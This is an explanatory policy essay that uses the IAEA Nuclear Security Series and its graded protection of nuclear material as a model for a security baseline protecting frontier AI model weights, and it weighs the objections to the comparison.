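# The IAEA Nuclear Security Series as a model for protecting frontier AI model weights

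## What the IAEA Nuclear Security Series is

The Nuclear Security Series is a set of publications in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, advises states on protecting nuclear and other radioactive material from theft and sabotage. The first volumes came out in 2006, but the central text, now No. 13 in the Series, began in 1972 as a booklet by a panel of experts. Specialists mostly call it INFCIRC/225, after the IAEA information circular that carries it. The Series does not bind any state by itself. Governments build on it with their own laws, descriptions of likely attackers and site defences, and they keep much of that secret. Countries might use a similar arrangement to agree on a baseline, or minimum level of protection, for the most capable ("frontier") AI models.

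### Security, safety and safeguards

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material. Searching workers as they leave a plutonium store is a security measure. Nuclear safety deals with accidents, for example by providing a spare cooling pump that starts when the main pump breaks down. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check whether a government is itself diverting nuclear material to weapons. For example, an inspector may count the fuel assemblies in a storage pond and compare the total with the state's declaration.

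Nuclear safety, security and material accounting overlap in practice, and their requirements sometimes conflict. *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, a 2018 guide to applying INFCIRC/225 (No. 27-G in the Series), gives the example of exit doors. Safety engineers want people to get out fast in a fire, while security staff want nobody to leave without a search. The IAEA suggests quick-release locks that set off an alarm, with arrangements to search evacuees before they leave the site. Other measures serve both purposes, such as keeping a plant's backup safety equipment in separate rooms so that a single fire or bomb is less likely to destroy all of it. Accounting for material also helps security, since an operator's records can expose an employee who steals a few grams at a time.

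### The four tiers

The IAEA sorts the Series into four tiers. The Nuclear Security Fundamentals set out the objective and essential elements of a state's nuclear security regime (its laws, institutions and site defences). The Recommendations cover the measures that states *should* take. The IAEA uses "should" to mean that there is an international consensus that states need to take the measure or an equivalent one. Implementing Guides such as No. 27-G describe ways states *could* take these measures. Technical Guidance covers narrow subjects in detail. For example, the *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems for Nuclear Material* (No. 40-T) covers how to choose, combine and evaluate a site's defences.

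How much detail belongs in the Recommendations is a matter of judgement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, wrote *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) because the IAEA has begun its first update of INFCIRC/225 in more than a decade. NTI argues that if the text is too vague, it becomes an aspiration that gives regulators and visiting reviewers nothing to measure against. If it is too prescriptive, it shuts out new methods and fits badly with many countries' legal systems. NTI would therefore keep outcomes and roles in the Recommendations and move technical methods and procedures to the lower tiers, where the IAEA can update them faster.

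The existing text does not follow this scheme neatly. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* (Everton, Bayer and Carlson, 2010), by three officials of Australia's safeguards office, explains why. INFCIRC/225 predates the Series, and many bilateral agreements to supply nuclear material name it as the standard of protection. Cutting it down to fit its tier would have removed detail those agreements relied on, so the drafters left in material that belongs in an Implementing Guide.

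The IAEA published three Recommendations documents in 2011, on nuclear material and facilities (No. 13), other radioactive material (No. 14) and material that has escaped regulatory control (No. 15). The Fundamentals on which they are meant to rest followed in 2013, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Glossary* (2020). Someone planning a similar series for AI could likewise publish recommendations before first principles are agreed.

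### From the 1972 panel to Revision 5

The IAEA's Director General convened the 1972 panel, whose *Recommendations for the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* practitioners remember as the "gray book". Another group of experts revised it, and the IAEA issued the result in 1975 as INFCIRC/225, the "blue book". *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (Matter, 2010) gives both nicknames in a short history prepared for IAEA instructors. An advisory group modified INFCIRC/225 in 1977 (Revision 1), and that version became a standard reference.

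The IAEA published Revision 2 of *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* in 1989. In the preface, Director General Hans Blix attributed the revision to twelve years of experience, a wish to treat theft and sabotage equally, and the new Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which had come into force in 1987. The committee that advised on the changes included participants and observers from 21 countries, among them the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan, Iraq and Cuba. States that did not trust one another could evidently still discuss fences, guards and alarms, perhaps because they did not have to describe their own security measures.

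Revision 3 (1993) brought the text further into line with the treaty. Revision 4 (1999) made larger changes, giving sabotage its own chapter and introducing the design basis threat, the state's description of the inside and outside attackers that a protection system must be designed to defeat. As Everton and colleagues recount, an expert group then drew a short list of objectives and principles from Revision 4, and the IAEA's Board of Governors endorsed it in September 2001. The work had started well before the September 11 attacks. In 2005 the parties to the Convention wrote the same list into an amendment.

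The IAEA published Revision 5 as *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). The drafters wanted it to match the amended Convention, fit the new Series and take account of terrorism after 2001, but their draft did not contain the word "terrorism". Everton and colleagues thought this was less odd than it looks, because since Revision 4 each state had been able to include whatever attackers it feared in its own threat description, so the common text could stay as it was.

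Revision 5 had to change one rule, which since 1977 had allowed states to protect very radioactive material less strictly because the radiation was expected to disable a thief before he got away. It added that a state should think carefully before relaxing protection in this way if its threat description includes attackers who are willing to die. Otherwise, it tightened existing provisions and put more emphasis on testing defences, including mock attacks by trained personnel.

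### Four objectives and twelve principles

Revision 5 has four objectives, up from two in Revision 4. Two are to protect nuclear material against theft ("unauthorized removal") and to protect material and facilities against sabotage. The other two apply after protection has failed, and are to locate and recover missing material and to limit the radiological effects of sabotage.

The objectives rest on twelve Fundamental Principles, lettered A to L. *Nuclear Security Recommendations on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials* (2011), a training workbook by the US Sandia National Laboratories, distinguishes three levels of actor: the state, the competent authority (the state body that regulates, inspects and enforces nuclear security) and the licence holder, which at a nuclear facility is the operator. The table groups the principles by which of these actors has the most work to do.

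| Main actor | Principle | What the actor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| State | A. Responsibility of the state | Build and maintain the whole protection regime |
| State | B. International transport | Keep material protected abroad until another state has properly taken over |
| State | C. Legislative and regulatory framework | Provide in law for requirements, licences, inspections and sanctions |
| State | G. Threat | Base protection on a current evaluation of the threat |
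| State | L. Confidentiality | Set rules for information that could help an attacker |
| Regulator | D. Competent authority | Apply the law with adequate powers and resources, independently of bodies that promote nuclear energy |
| Regulator | H. Graded approach | Demand more protection where an attack would do more harm |
| Regulator | I. Defence in depth | Require several layers that an attacker has to overcome |
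| Operator | E. Licence holders | Carry the prime responsibility for protecting the site |
| Operator | J. Quality assurance | Run programmes that give confidence that the measures meet the requirements |
| Operator | K. Contingency plans | Prepare and exercise the response to an attack |
| All three | F. Security culture | Give security due priority throughout the organisation |

The sorting is approximate. Only the state can create a regulator in the first place, and authorities as well as operators need contingency plans.

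### Who does what

The IAEA itself plays a small part in nuclear security. In 1989 it disclaimed any responsibility for providing, supervising or implementing a state's protection system, and it promised assistance only to states that asked for it. It has since expanded that assistance, and *Securing Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2017) lists guidance, advisory missions, training and facility upgrades, but states must still ask for it. IAEA inspectors have no role in security equivalent to the one they play in safeguards.

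Most of the work falls to the state, which assesses the threat, passes the laws and assigns licensing, inspection, enforcement, armed response, computer security and checks on staff. Countries divide these tasks among ministries and agencies in different ways. In No. 27-G, the IAEA deliberately left parts of the division open but insisted that each state define its own arrangement precisely.

Who is responsible also depends on the kind of rule the regulator writes. If the regulator sets a result, such as stopping specified attackers before they reach the store, the operator has to show that its defences achieve it. If the regulator prescribes specific measures instead, the operator is responsible only for making each one work, and the state is responsible for whether they are enough together. If they are not, an operator can follow every rule and still be badly protected.

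### One plant's security plan

Paragraphs 3.23 to 3.30 of No. 13 deal with the operator. Suppose a company wants to make reactor fuel from plutonium and will hold enough to fall into Category I, the class that needs the strongest protection. Under these paragraphs, the company should consider security, along with safety and material accounting, when choosing the site and drawing the layout.

The regulator then gives the company the parts of the design basis threat that it needs, so the company must be able to protect secret information before it can write its security plan. The company submits the plan with its licence application. The plan covers how the defences will be designed, evaluated, implemented and maintained, and how the plant will respond to an attack. In No. 27-G the IAEA suggests that it list every target on the site, say whether the concern with each is theft, sabotage or both,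 and include arrangements for moving plutonium between protected areas. The company must also document how it will protect sensitive information, including what it shares with contractors.

The regulator reviews the plan and either approves it or sends it back. Once approved, the plan becomes a condition of the licence, so breaching it breaches the licence, and inspectors check the plant against the plan. If the company wants to switch off some perimeter cameras for two weeks of building work, it must get approval first, because even a temporary change like this weakens detection. For a minor change that doesn't weaken security, it only has to notify the regulator within an agreed time.

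If an exercise shows that the guards reach the plutonium store too late, the company should compensate at once, for instance by posting more guards near the store, and then propose a permanent fix for the regulator to approve. The plan is reviewed at intervals the regulator sets, and whenever the company brings in a new type or quantity of nuclear material. If the threat changes, the whole process starts again, because the plan is based on that threat.

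### Public requirements, secret particulars

Anyone can download No. 13 from the IAEA's website. The guide to implementing it is also public and has an appendix with an annotated outline of a security plan. Operators of real plants share their completed plans only with the regulator and the few others who need them. The advice to have a design basis threat is public too, but the threat descriptions are generally secret, as are the known weaknesses of each site.

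This split is older than the Series. The 1989 text already advised states to protect "specific or detailed information" about their defences, and Principle L later made this a principle. The public part can be published because it describes no particular place. For example, reading that a plutonium store should have several layers of protection does not tell a thief how to get through them.

The drawback is that other countries cannot tell whether the secret part is any good. Blix conceded in 1989 that how well a state protects its material is "not a matter of indifference to other States", since material stolen in one country can be made into a weapon in another.

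### Model weights and sensitive AI research

In AI, the thing to protect is a file of numbers, called weights, which make up most of a current AI model. The weights start out random. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights until the output improves. To run the finished model, a fairly short program combines the user's input with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. A strong model differs from a useless one of the same design in the values of its weights.

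Someone who copies the weights can therefore run the model without repeating the training, given suitable chips and software. Copying is easy by comparison, since a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The thief also escapes most of the owner's controls. A company that offers its model over the internet can watch for misuse, filter answers and close accounts, but only on its own servers. A thief can leave out the filters and train the copy further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. However, the thief does not get the company's later improvements or the computing power to serve millions of users.

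A stock count can reveal the theft of plutonium but not the copying of model weights, because copying leaves the original in place. The nuclear objective of locating and recovering stolen material also has no obvious counterpart for weights, because an owner who finds one copy cannot know that there are no others.

Sensitive AI research is the knowledge related to the weights. It includes training methods, meaning the choices of data, settings and algorithms that let a developer reach a given ability with less computing power. A rival who learns these methods can build a comparable model without stealing one, and an employee can leave with some of them memorized. It also includes unpublished results, such as an internal test showing that a model can break into well-defended computer networks, or a record of which expensive experiments failed. The category also covers security designs, such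 as where the weights are stored, who holds the keys and how the monitoring works.

Security designs closely match the nuclear definition of sensitive information because they would help an attacker reach the target, whereas training methods are themselves a target. This difference affects the role of computer security. In No. 27-G, the IAEA treats a computer attack as something that helps an adversary remove nuclear material or sabotage a plant. A thief still has to physically remove plutonium, but can steal model weights through a computer attack alone.

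## Which part of the nuclear system AI security could copy

AI governance could borrow from the IAEA's safeguards or from its security guidance, which place very different demands on governments. Most people who call for an "IAEA for AI" mean safeguards and the wider effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. A security baseline for model weights would borrow mainly from the security guidance.

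### Two kinds of nuclear agreement

In safeguards, the IAEA has to reach its own conclusion about each state, so it compares several kinds of information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) groups these into what the state declares, what the IAEA collects itself (mostly through inspections) and everything else, such as news reports or tips from other states. A nuclear facility files an itemised list of the type, quantity, form and location of its material, and the IAEA compares the list with its own measurements to see whether anything is missing. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept these checks to prove they are keeping that promise.

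States can follow nuclear security guidance without letting a foreign inspector see the plutonium or know which room it is in. NTI calls the IAEA's INFCIRC/225 a "guidance standard", which each state meets in its own way.

Writers on AI have paid little attention to this side of the nuclear system. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern arms control, non-proliferation, the IAEA as an institution or the regulation of nuclear power, and the review describes none that takes the Nuclear Security Series as its model. The closest deals partly with computer security at nuclear facilities.

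People who know both fields have mostly asked the reverse question, whether AI could help someone attack a nuclear site. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) both address this question, although Case Lackner used to be scientific secretary of the IAEA's Nuclear Security Guidance Committee. Using the Series as a model for AI security therefore seems to be an untested analogy with no author to credit.

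### What each would require

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a possible safeguards system for AI. A company planning a training run above a set amount of computing power would notify its government and, eventually, submit a risk assessment and wait for approval. An International AI Agency would agree common standards with governments and check that governments followed them. Some checks could be remote. For example, an auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, because a chip busy with an undeclared training run might answer late. Inspectors could visit later. Under a companion treaty, only states whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips, which would give states a reason to join. Belfield thinks building these institutions may take years or decades.

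Krawec looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 safeguards tools. For the itemised list of nuclear material, she suggests a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips and memory to cooling systems. She considers this unlikely in the near term, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the reports. The tool she finds most feasible is a public database of news, research papers and shipping information about AI, which researchers could build without anyone's consent.

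Safeguards for AI could also make theft easier. Belfield expects independent testers to need access to the models and perhaps to the weights, and every tester who holds a copy is another target. He suggests pilot projects to find inspection methods that don't leak information.

Security guidance would commit a state to less internationally but still require plenty of work at home. The closest existing proposal is in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND. The report examines seven US systems for enforcing security standards, including the nuclear one, and outlines four options for AI. Under the strictest, a developer registers its model, assesses its own security and submits a security plan. The regulator assigns the developer a risk tier, reviews the plan and inspects the site, and government specialists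 try to break in. A developer that falls short must correct the problem and may face penalties, and the regulator can suspend its operations.

This is much like nuclear licensing. Mitch and colleagues expect it to give the most security of their four options and to burden industry the most. Their ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews, and cover only the United States. They conclude that such a system needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. International guidance can supply the requirements, but each state would have to supply the rest.

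| | Safeguards and non-proliferation | Security guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show other states that a government is keeping its promises | Keep thieves and saboteurs out |
| What a state accepts | Common rules on training or chips, and an international agency that checks them | Common recommendations, which it puts into its own law |
| Who inspects companies | National regulators and international inspectors | National regulators, with foreign reviewers only by invitation |
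| What companies provide | Notice of large training runs, hardware inventories and access for testers | A security plan, for their own government |
| Why a state would join | Access to advanced chips | Protection of its own companies, and reputation |
| What has to exist first | An international agency with real powers | A competent regulator in each state |

### The case for the comparison

Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies, because training frontier models takes huge, expensive and visible data centres. If past trends continued, a single training run in 2030 could use five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people.

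The chips also come from very few suppliers. Belfield compares them with the goods on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a set of countries that coordinate their nuclear exports. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

He also argues that malicious people may steal frontier models, which may help them make cyber-weapons and even biological weapons. Governments will therefore want to know that insecure development in another country is not putting them at risk. Blix made the same point about nuclear material in 1989.

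These reasons do not all support the same kind of agreement. Having few developers helps in either case, since a few governments could agree on a security baseline that covered most of the important sites. The concentrated chip supply mainly helps a government stop others from training a model, and does much less to stop a thief from running one. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, but a single server with eight recent AI chips has enough memory to hold a one-terabyte model. Hatz notes that Girish Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on chips, similarly warn that the spread of trained weights could undermine those controls and has no direct nuclear parallel. So even a government that prefers chip controls needs good security for the weights, or thieves can get around the controls.

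Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs, for instance because algorithms improved or developers learned to spread training over many small sites. Security guidance depends less on that assumption. A cheaply trained model would still be worth protecting if it was dangerous and hard to reproduce, although there might be many more companies to regulate.

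### The case against

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison for three reasons. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology. The most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is the bomb, whereas businesses and armed forces use AI for many purposes, most of them unrelated to weapons.

Horowitz and Kahn also describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no such ingredient comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced ones into China, and Chinese manufacturers may catch up. Software is even harder to control, because people can copy it indefinitely and companies profit from making it widely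 available.

Their last reason is that AI has no equivalent of going nuclear. Even an old, crude bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of an AI system rises gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence might change this, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. They worry that the nuclear comparison makes people too hopeful about controlling the spread of models and diverts effort from more practical work.

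Belfield had already answered some similar criticisms. He responds to the complaint that AI is intangible by arguing that only the trained model is, and that inspectors could monitor a training run much as they monitor uranium enrichment. Where governments disagree about the risks, he expects tests of new models to provide evidence. He also rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed, since most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations.

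The reply about training is reasonable if the aim is to control who trains models. But it doesn't answer the objection for someone protecting weights, because Belfield agrees that the finished model is intangible.

### Which objections apply to security guidance

The breadth of AI's uses is mostly a problem for non-proliferation, because enforcing a treaty that allows civilian uses and forbids some military ones requires telling them apart. A company can guard its weights without knowing what its customers will do with the model. But the breadth of uses also makes weights harder to guard. Plutonium can be kept in one vault that is rarely opened, while a company that sells access to a popular model has to keep the weights running on chips in many data centres around the clock, perhaps in several countries.

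The lack of a controllable ingredient also matters less for security guidance, which only requires owners to be able to control their own copies. A company can keep unreleased weights from others for as long as its defences hold. It can't stop a rival from training an equally good model, so protecting the weights may only delay the spread of its model's abilities.

The IAEA can define Category I by the type and weight of nuclear material because a bomb needs a certain amount. AI has no comparable quantity, and its value rises gradually, so whoever writes an AI security baseline would have to choose the point at which strict protection starts.

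The warning about inflated hopes would apply to security guidance if governments presented it as a way to stop AI from spreading. The guidance is only meant to make particular models harder to steal. Horowitz and Kahn favour international standards organisations such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and a security baseline would look more like the kind of agreement they prefer than like the NPT.

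Security guidance is weaker than safeguards because it gives states no right to check one another's security, which they will want to do if one state's carelessness endangers the rest. Governments would probably rarely invite one another to visit, since some of them may be the most likely to steal one another's models.

Hatz's review also covers doubts about secrecy itself. Toby Ord, a philosopher, found that Soviet spies had penetrated the wartime bomb project despite its secrecy, and he expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak in the same way even under security as strict as that at Los Alamos. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage an organisation's decision-making and the trust that international cooperation needs.

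Ord's evidence concerns ideas, which people can remember. Nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, so his argument is stronger against protecting AI research than against protecting weights. Zaidi and Dafoe's concern applies to both, though a company can keep the location of its weights secret and still be open about what its model can do.

### Recovering stolen weights

Recovering stolen material matters a lot in nuclear security because the material is scarce. Case Lackner and Kara describe access to it as the main bottleneck for a non-state group that wants a crude bomb, since enough information to build one may already be public. If the police find stolen plutonium before the group has built anything, the group has to obtain more.

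Seizing a drive of stolen weights may achieve nothing, since the thief may have other copies. There may also be no long building phase during which to catch the thief, because someone with suitable chips could run the model on the day of the theft. Weight security therefore depends much more than nuclear security on stopping a theft before it is complete.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that copying the files would be trivial for someone with "unthrottled access", but limiting outgoing traffic would slow the theft. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to leave through a connection of one gigabit per second. If the company limits all outgoing traffic from the system that holds the weights to ten megabits per second, the same file takes more than nine days, which gives the security team that long to notice and cut the connection. The walls around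 a plutonium store similarly delay a thief until the guards arrive. But a traffic limit doesn't help against an employee who can plug in a drive.

Once thieves have a complete copy, defenders can only limit the harm. The company could tell governments what the model can do, and software makers could hurry to fix the kinds of weakness it is good at finding. The closest nuclear objective is to limit the radiological effects of sabotage. A baseline for AI could replace the nuclear objective to "locate and recover" with detecting the theft quickly and warning the people it endangers.

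### How long secrecy lasts

Plutonium stolen in 1990 would still be usable in a bomb today. Stolen model weights lose their value much faster because other developers release comparable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses an index of many test results to measure how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, whose owners keep the weights private. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, compared with about three months in an October 2025 estimate.

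For example, Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. The model scored 151.6 on the index, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier. The margins of error on the two scores overlap, so the lag in any one case is approximate.

The lag seems longer for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute had put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

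On these figures, someone who steals the best closed model gains only a few months over someone who waits for a comparable free one. Horowitz and Kahn similarly conclude that controlling the most advanced chips achieves less if open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes.

A few months can still matter. In the same collection, Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received the updates. If only a closed model could do this for the first six months, software makers would have that time to speed up their updates, unless someone stole the model.

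The lead from a theft could also be longer than the averages. Epoch AI compares available models, but a thief inside a company's network might take one that the company has not yet released. The lag also depends on a few open-weight developers. If they stopped publishing their best models, stolen weights would stay valuable for longer.

A state might build one vault for a fixed stock of plutonium, but an AI company has to keep securing new models, because each one soon becomes the most worth stealing. It could, however, relax the protection of an old model once equally capable ones are free to download, which would make strict security cheaper to sustain.

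### Imitating a model from its answers

A rival can also learn from a model without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The result is usually an imperfect copy. The developer needs its own chips and a reasonably good model to start from, and its model learns only what the answers reveal. If the original refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, the developer gets only refusals to train on. Someone who steals the weights does not have these limitations.

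An AI company's customers receive samples of the ability the company is trying to protect. The nuclear system has no equivalent, since power stations do not supply plutonium with their electricity.

Limits on outgoing traffic slow down the theft of weights but do little to stop an imitator from copying a model through its answers. A million answers of a thousand words each come to about six gigabytes of text, less than one per cent of the size of a one-terabyte model, and the company sends them out on purpose. The company can check who its customers are, limit how much each can ask and look for groups of accounts that ask suspiciously systematic questions, but these commercial defences work badly if the imitator spreads its questions over enough accounts. A security baseline could include such measures, but they would have little in common with protecting a plutonium store.

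Distillation also complicates the figures on open-weight models. In April 2026, Epoch AI published an article by Anson Ho on whether Chinese and open-model companies could keep up with the frontier through distillation, among other means. If distillation accounts for much of their progress, better control of frontier models' answers would make these companies lag further behind and make stolen weights more valuable. If they are catching up mainly through their own research, such control would make little difference. A developer can only distil a model that it can question, so a company that keeps a model entirely in-house needs to guard only against theft and leaks.

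## Grading what is protected by the harm its theft could cause

Strong security is expensive, so a baseline needs a rule for deciding which targets get it. The nuclear system uses the graded approach, which sets protection by the harm an attack would do. The chance of an attack matters too, but the IAEA acknowledges in No. 27-G that it is very hard to quantify, and suggests that planners may assume that someone will attempt one. They can then compare targets by how easily an attack would succeed and how bad the consequences would be.

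### The three categories of nuclear material

The worst consequence of a theft is a bomb, so the IAEA sorts nuclear material by how hard it would be to make one from it. The category depends mainly on mass and, for uranium, on enrichment, which is the share of uranium-235. This isotope can sustain a chain reaction but makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. These are the categories in Revision 5 for material that has not become highly radioactive in a reactor:

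| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to at least 10% but less than 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
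| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched above the natural level but below 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

Under No. 13, a site should keep Category III material at least inside a limited access area, where it controls who enters. Category II material belongs in a protected area, which lies inside the limited access area and has a physical barrier around it. Category I material belongs in an inner area, which lies inside the protected area and has further defences.

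Smaller quantities, along with natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, need only "prudent management practice", which amounts to the ordinary care a responsible owner takes of valuable or hazardous goods. The same applies to waste in a form that would not spread easily, if nobody could practicably recover or reuse the nuclear material in it.

Suppose a site has 30 kg of uranium enriched to exactly 20%. It contains 6 kg of uranium-235, which puts it in Category I because the amount is more than 5 kg. If the operator blends in another 380 grams of uranium-238, the enrichment drops to 19.75%. The material still contains 6 kg of uranium-235 but is now in Category III, because uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% reaches Category II only at 10 kg of uranium-235. The operator could move it from the inner area to the limited access area, although it is almost as useful to a bomb-maker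 as before.

The example works only if the masses count uranium-235 alone. An appendix to No. 27-G defines each quantity this way, as the mass of uranium-235 in uranium of the stated enrichment. If the 6 kg were the weight of all the uranium, the 20% material would contain only 1.2 kg of uranium-235 and start in Category II.

### Radiation, dilution and separate buildings

A state may lower the category of used reactor fuel by one level if the absorbed radiation dose one metre from the unshielded fuel would exceed 1 gray per hour. At that rate, a thief handling the fuel would begin to suffer serious health effects in less than an hour.

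Ordinary power-reactor fuel starts no higher than Category III but moves up to Category II in the reactor, because some of its uranium turns into plutonium. Plutonium typically makes up about 1% of the used fuel, so 200 kg of fuel contains about 2 kg of plutonium, enough for Category I. The radiation rule then brings it down to Category II. A laboratory with a few used rods may have much less plutonium and could reasonably treat them as Category III. As the radiation fades, a state may have to raise the category again.

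The operator also has to consider how much a thief could collect in one attack. The IAEA gives the example of two buildings in the same protected area, each with 4 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Each building alone would be Category II, but if one group could steal from both, the 8 kg belong in Category I. The operator can avoid the upgrade if the regulator agrees that a single adversary is unlikely to get the material from both, for example because different staff run each building.

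For mixtures, No. 27-G suggests dividing each material's mass by its Category I threshold and adding the results. A mixture is Category I if the sum is 1 or more. For 1 kg of plutonium and 4 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the sum is 1/2 plus 4/5, or 1.3, so together they are Category I, although neither would be alone. Uranium enriched to less than 20% is not counted, so a site could add tonnes of it without getting closer to Category I.

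The table also leaves out dilution and chemical form, which No. 13 lists among the factors that affect how useful material is for a bomb. A thief who wants a kilogram of plutonium from a dilute mixture has to carry off much more material and then process it. The IAEA notes that sorting only by element, isotope and quantity can lead to excessive protection, and it lets states consider other properties once their effect has been evaluated and documented.

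### The dispute over 19.75% uranium

High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) is enriched to between 10% and 20%, while most commercial power reactors use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%. Many companies developing new reactors want HALEU, and most favour 19.75%, because higher enrichment nearly always makes the design easier but governments discourage 20% or more. Some of the planned reactors would contain several tonnes of HALEU. One tonne at 19.75% is in Category II, although it contains 197.5 kg of uranium-235, almost forty times the Category I threshold for uranium at 20%.

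Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, argue that the 20% enrichment line was never a technical limit. In 1954 the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied uranium of various enrichments for the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10% could not make a weapon in any quantity, but that enough uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% could. It therefore allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20% only in small quantities. Later US security rules exempted any quantity below 20%. The reasons for the change remain classified.

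Kemp and colleagues suggest that the change made some sense at the time. HALEU was rare and went mainly to research reactors. Each had too little for a bomb, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several at once. The industry also expected to run on plutonium, which is much more attractive to a bomb-maker. But the industry never came to rely on plutonium, and a single new reactor may now contain enough HALEU for a weapon.

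"The Weapons Potential of High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium" uses published data to estimate that several hundred kilograms to about a tonne of this uranium (HALEU), enriched to 19.75%, could produce an explosion at least as large as the one at Hiroshima. The paper recommends a new study by the weapons laboratories, with independent review. In the meantime, it would limit the enrichment of power-reactor fuel to 10% or 12%, or else require Category I protection for large quantities of HALEU. According to the paper, Category II protection aims to detect a theft early, while Category I protection has to prevent it.

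In an open letter, the American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, agreed that the subject was important but raised concerns about the article. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the argument unconvincing and warned that a lower limit would have real drawbacks for nuclear technology. They want a risk-benefit assessment to determine the maximum enrichment.

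The argument about costs works better against an enrichment limit than against stronger guarding. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, proposes protecting HALEU much like Category I material once it contains about 20 kg of uranium-235, which at 19.75% enrichment means roughly 100 kg of uranium. Reactor companies could keep their fuel but would have to pay for more security. Lyman acknowledges that public reports by US national laboratories call the direct use of HALEU in weapons impractical, though not impossible. Even so, a rule that never places HALEU in Category I, whatever the quantity, is hard to defend.

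The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, replied to the article in a letter to *Science*, which it also published itself (NNSA, 2025). *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2025) reports that the agency was finalising plans to commission a study from the US National Academies. The letter listed reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form as important factors, which is close to grading by attractiveness to a bomb-maker. NTI wants the IAEA to research how useful HALEU would be to thieves and saboteurs at different enrichments, and to use the results in its current revision of INFCIRC/225.

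Complaints about the table date back at least to the 1989 edition, in which the IAEA recorded in a footnote that several member states wanted the categories reviewed "as soon as possible". A simple table is easy to apply, but people design around its thresholds, and a threshold can stay in place long after the circumstances that justified it have changed.

### What could replace mass and enrichment

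A given mass of plutonium will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is now. A model's size in terabytes is a much less reliable guide to the harm its theft could cause, because a small new model can be more capable than a large old one. Extra copies of the same weights also do not add to that harm the way extra plutonium does. A thief needs only one copy, so each copy needs the full protection of its category.

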